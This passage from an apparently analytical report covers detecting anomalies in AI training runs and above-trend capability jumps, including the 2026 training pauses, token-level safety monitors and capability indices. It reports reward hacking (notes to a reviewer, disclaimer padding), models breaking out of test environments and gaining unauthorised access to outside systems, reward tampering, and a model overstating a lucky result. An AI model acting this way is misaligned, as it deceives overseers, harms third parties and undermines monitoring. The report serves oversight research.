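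5. Read transcripts of the tasks that the model has newly solved, and some of the ones it failed, since failed attempts to cheat don't raise the score. If the model has tools that could affect other systems, cut off its network access and do this step first.
6. Go back to the earlier checkpoint and train through the same period again. First use the same data on different hardware, then change one suspected cause at a time.
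7. Decide whether to continue, go back or halt.

An exact rerun can find hardware faults that general tests miss. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a system at ByteDance for finding GPUs that silently return wrong results. Some of these GPUs pass standard stress tests and fail only on particular training data, so the system replays the exact work that led to the failure. It has handled 40 incidents in production. But one failure to reproduce a result doesn't prove that the hardware was at fault. In the 540-billion-parameter run that Kumar and colleagues cite, replaying the batch that had set off a spike didn't reliably cause another spike.

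The decision in step 7 depends on whether the error affected only the measurement or also what the model learned. If a grading program was too lenient in a benchmark that the model doesn't train on, the team can fix the program and continue from the latest checkpoint. If training rewarded the model for exploiting the same program, the model has changed, and the team may have to return to an earlier checkpoint. If the gain is genuine, the team records the cause, updates the expected curve and continues. If the checks find no explanation, the team could continue but delay the next larger run until it has more evidence.

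In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the environments. The company describes the signs in the model's writing and doesn't mention a jump in reward. A chart of the honesty reward alone might have shown a rise that looked like success.

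A later experiment suggests that ignoring such exploits can have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments with loopholes in their scoring. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

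### The training pauses of 2026

Control charts played no part in the best-known halts to training in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety policy. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

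OpenAI also introduced a rule for responding to alarms. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. These check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Nolan described this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, the teams are responsible for it.

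This rule makes pausing the default, so people have to justify continuing. That makes sense when a model may be attacking another system, but it would be a bad rule for most statistical alarms. Thirty minutes is enough to measure a checkpoint again, but not to write new tests or rerun training. In the earlier example, 50 metrics at 200 checkpoints produced about 13.5 false alarms. If each one paused the run for a day, a 60-day run would take nearly two weeks longer. A team could set a deadline without pausing the run, for example by requiring someone to finish the quick checks within a day and delaying the next larger run if they aren't done.

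The monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute that the monitored models use to generate output. If generating attempts took half the compute of a \$5 million RL run, monitoring would add about \$500,000, as much as 100 investigations at the earlier figure of \$5,000 each. A chart of reward and held-out loss costs almost nothing, because the team already measures both. But it would miss the rare, dangerous actions that OpenAI's system is meant to catch, because they don't change the average.

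Anthropic's pause had a similar origin. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It then paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that most RL had resumed by the end of August, while some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. For its evaluations, Anthropic built a detector that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It added a similar detector to the RL environments, modified to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

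Anthropic was already having trouble keeping up with alarms that spring. Its teams were producing RL environments faster than staff could vet them, and a person had to make a decision about each flagged one. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for faults including reward hacking and broken tasks. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept faulty environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

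## Tests for above-trend capability across successive models

At least two AI companies already test for better-than-expected results, but they compare finished models rather than points within a training run. Each company combines a model's benchmark scores into a capability index, fits a trend to its past models and investigates a new model that lands well above that trend. This is in effect a control chart with a sloping centre line and one point per model.

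### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't support a trend over several years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks with a method similar to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. The expected score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ is

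$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score rises with capability. On a benchmark with $D = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50%, one with 2.5 scores 82% and one with 3 scores 95%.

The team had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce these scores. The team can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the team fixes them by choosing values for one benchmark. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

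Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale. The two anchor models are 0.84 units apart on that scale, so this rate equals about 13 points a year on Epoch's scale.

Estimates are least precise for the strongest models. At a score of 95% the curve is nearly flat, so an error of one percentage point in the score changes the estimated capability about five times as much as it would at 50%. A new model that does very well on almost every available test therefore has a very uncertain index value, when a company most wants to know how far ahead the model is.

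The paper also tests whether the index can reveal a sudden acceleration. The researchers fitted two line segments to capability over time, let the program choose the breakpoint, and divided the second slope by the first. In simulations with moderate noise, they could detect a doubled pace within two or three months. But their example settings have about 600 models over ten years, or 10 to 15 every two or three months, and a single company releases far fewer.

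The test also signalled an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If one period in ten contained an acceleration and the test caught 90% of such accelerations, only about 21% of its signals would be correct. Ho and colleagues call their method "ad hoc" and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate. They suggest that sequential testing, the field that CUSUM charts come from, might do better.

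On real data, they found a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90% and says it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, the break came several months before those models appeared.

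### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a version of this test. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic wants to know how much of any acceleration AI has caused, but it first checks whether the overall pace has risen. It reasons that AI can't be accelerating progress if the pace hasn't risen, so someone has to look for the cause only when it has.

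That reasoning is incomplete because help from AI could offset a slowdown elsewhere, such as in the supply of computing power. An imprecise test can also miss a real acceleration.

In this case the first warning came before the test, when early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version, which it had never done before. This is a rare published example of a company delaying its next step because a model in training looked unusually strong.

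Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both the public and internal benchmarks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. For the trend, Anthropic uses each model's highest-scoring configuration and leaves out models that don't advance the frontier. It then fits two line segments and calculates the ratio of their slopes. Anthropic placed the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

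Removing families of benchmarks or groups of models left the ratio relatively stable. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This is a sensible check for false alarms, but there are too few past models to estimate how often they occur. If five earlier releases produced none, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

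### Breakpoints and benchmark selection

A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, quotes figures from the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The trend through eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it.

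The slope ratio varies so much because it depends on the time between the release of the model at the breakpoint and that of Mythos Preview. Suppose the breakpoint model lies exactly on the old trend, and a straight line joins it to Mythos Preview. If it came out six months before Mythos Preview, the new slope is $13.6 + 5.8/0.5 = 25.2$ points a year, a ratio of 1.9. If it came out two months before, the new slope is 48.4 points a year and the ratio is 3.6. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the old trend in both cases, so that distance is a better statistic to chart than the ratio.

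A ratio based on two models released close together is also very noisy. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, the slope between two models released two months apart has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points a year. The ratio would then exceed 2 about 5% of the time even without acceleration.

Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Companies have different strengths, which a single number hides. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a model improves by 10 points on coding tests and not at all on anything else, an index that behaves like a weighted average rises by 6 points when coding has 60% of the weight and by 3 points when it has 30%. Anthropic uses the benchmarks that its teams regularly track, which avoids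 picking tests to get a particular answer, but those teams presumably track what they are trying to improve.

### How far above the trend is surprising

With so few models, the limits have to allow for errors in the fitted line and in the estimated scatter. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the past models around the line, the standard error for predicting a new model is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_{\text{new}} - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}},$$

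where $x$ is the release date. For eight equally spaced models and a ninth at the next interval, this is $1.27s$. The equivalent of three sigma with 6 degrees of freedom is 4.90, so the new model must be $4.90 \times 1.27 \approx 6.2$ residual standard deviations above the line. With 20 past models, the figure would be about 3.8.

By this rule, 5.8 points is a signal only if the scatter is below about 0.93 points. Anthropic describes its past trend as steady, so scatter that small is possible. But the score for Mythos Preview alone has a standard error of about 1.7 points, based on a later system card that reports a score of 158.9 with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If earlier models had errors of that size, the limit would be 10.5 points above the line.

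Even these intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The subsets overlap heavily, so their results vary less than results from entirely new benchmarks would. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the standard deviation across subsets is only $\sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.5$ times the true standard error. The index isn't a simple average, and some errors affect all models equally, which leaves the distance from the trend unchanged, but the real uncertainty could still be considerably larger than the error bars show.

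The data are therefore a good reason to investigate Mythos Preview, but they wouldn't trigger a strict three-sigma rule unless the past models lay very close to the trend line. Further evidence had to come from later models.

### The models that followed

The table lists the scores from Anthropic's system cards in order of release. The positions are relative to the trend before Mythos Preview.

| Model | Index | 95% interval | Benchmarks used | Position |
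|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | Not given with this score | 5.8 above |
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | Not given | 11 | About on trend |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Not given | 11 | About on trend |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 | Above |

The benchmarks change from one release to the next, and Anthropic refits the whole index each time, so past scores move slightly. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25. It also reported scores for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the same 11, which makes the comparison much more reliable. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on those evaluations.

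According to Anthropic, the Mythos 5 results suggest that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump in capability. If Mythos Preview had started an acceleration in which each model speeds up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend. Instead, it was above the old trend by about the same amount, as though the trend had shifted upwards and kept its slope.

This is the right comparison, but one more model can't settle whether the slope has doubled. Anthropic was testing Mythos 5 by June 2026, about two months after it published the results for Mythos Preview. In two months, the old slope would add 2.3 points and a doubled slope 4.5. The measured gain was 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the two measurements are independent. That is very close to the gain expected under the old slope, but it is also within one standard error of the gain expected under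 the doubled slope.

Opus 5 is the first Opus model to score above the trend. Anthropic doesn't interpret this as a further change in slope, though it calls the picture "not conclusive". It also treats Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and leaves it out of the slope calculation, even though the model has the highest score so far. This is defensible because the difference from Mythos 5 is well within the error bars. But the calculation then depends on someone's judgment about which models count, and it would be better to write the rule down before seeing the scores.

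Anthropic's chart for Opus 5 still shows the line fitted before Mythos Preview. This is good practice because refitting the line would make the jump harder to see.

A faulty benchmark can also distort comparisons between models. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model tries to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic found that this test had been running on different types of processor. With the processor type held constant, the result for Opus 4.6 rose by 2% and the result for Opus 4.7 by 46%, which changed the apparent improvement between them from 16% to 65%. One such error matters less in an index, which averages over many tests, but a hardware change that affects many of those tests could distort the whole trend.

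### What caused the jump

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that the bend before Mythos Preview doesn't reflect a doubling of the pace by AI.

Anthropic's first piece of evidence is that human researchers made the advances it can identify. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had no significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal sensitive research. External reviewers received more information.

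The second is that any AI that helped build Mythos Preview was an earlier model, so even if AI caused an acceleration, that would be weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself can help build its successors.

The third concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (geometric mean). Research also needs computing for experiments, so Anthropic estimates that overall progress speeds up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a power of researchers' output, the exponent is $\ln 2 / \ln 40 \approx 0.19$, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by about 30%.

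Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a human's plan. In another example from the same system card, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. One run was about two standard deviations faster than usual, and the model recorded it as a new best. A company that delegates research to AI could easily mistake this sort of luck for progress.

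Only the interviews directly address why Mythos Preview was above the trend. The timing argument is about which model would be responsible, and the other two arguments are about work that staff did after Mythos Preview existed. Those two help indirectly, because weaker models would probably have helped staff less. But the interviews have the usual weakness of explanations given after the signal, and the people interviewed may overestimate their own contribution. Anthropic could test the explanation by training small models with and without the new methods and measuring how much of the gain the methods account for.

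Outsiders have mostly suggested that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was bigger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes much of the jump to larger or better pretraining and cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier above Opus. If so, the jump might be temporary. The post also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi takes Opus 4.7's return to the trend as a sign that size made the difference.

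Ho and colleagues find that capability rises by about 0.17 units each time training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), which allows a rough estimate of the extra compute this would take. If Anthropic's points are similar to Epoch's, 5.8 points are about 0.24 units, which would take $e^{0.24/0.17} \approx 4$ times the compute expected from the trend. Estimates based on different model families range from about 3 to 8 times. The blog post gives a guess of around $10^{27}$ operations for Mythos Preview, which would be about in line with the industry's long-term trend, but reports finding no reliable figures for Anthropic's recent models.

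Size is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern because Opus 5 scored about as high as Mythos 5 without belonging to the larger tier. Opus 5 could still have benefited from size indirectly, for example by learning from a larger model's output. A company that knows how much compute each of its models used could remove much of this uncertainty by predicting each model's index from its compute as well as its date. A model that was above the trend only because it was bigger would then have a residual near zero.

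### Google DeepMind's index

Google DeepMind tracks its models with its own General Capability Index. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

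An independent index gives some support to an explanation based on model size. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came out more than seven months earlier and was Google's last proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Argon scored only 12 points more than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. When a company releases several small models and then a large one, the large one tends to land above a trend that includes the small ones, even if the company's methods have improved at a constant rate. Argon also only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it was a bigger surprise relative to Google's own models than to the industry's.

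A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind put more weight on AI's contribution. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

The two accounts may be compatible. If each further gain in capability takes more research than the last, a lab needs ever more effort to keep the index rising in a straight line, and AI could supply a large share of that effort. This would be a problem for Anthropic's approach, because a steady trend wouldn't rule out a large contribution from AI. The company's view may also have changed between October and November, and an executive describing his lab's progress has more reason to emphasise self-improvement than a company does when writing a safety report.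 Comparing the two statements would require an estimate of how much slower progress would have been without AI, and neither includes one.

### Pausing when progress doubles in pace

The research organisation Forethought has proposed that developers pause when there is a doubling in the pace of software progress, meaning gains from better algorithms and methods rather than more hardware. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, this rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI caused the acceleration. That avoids an argument that could last for months, but it also means a breakthrough made by humans could trigger the pause.

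A capability index is poorly suited to enforcing such a rule. Ho and colleagues estimate that software progress would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with compute held constant, out of a total of 0.55. If software progress doubled, the total would rise to about 0.85, a slope ratio of only 1.5, so a test that looks for a ratio of 2 would miss it. The overall pace could also double without any change in software progress, if the contribution from compute rose from 0.25 to 0.80 units a year. The software estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so doubled software progress could produce a ratio between 1.2 and 1.9.

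Detection would also be slow. Suppose the pace on Anthropic's index doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year. With eight past models and a scatter of 1 point, a new model would take about five and a half months to reach the limit, 6.2 points above the old line. With a scatter of 1.7 points, detection would take more than nine months. Lowering the limit would speed up detection but cause more needless pauses.

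A developer could measure software progress more directly by training small models with last year's methods and with this year's, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same held-out loss. It could repeat these runs with several seeds to get a usable standard deviation, which is impossible with a handful of flagship models. The small runs would miss methods that only help at large scale. For those, the index would still be useful as a reason to investigate rather than to pause.
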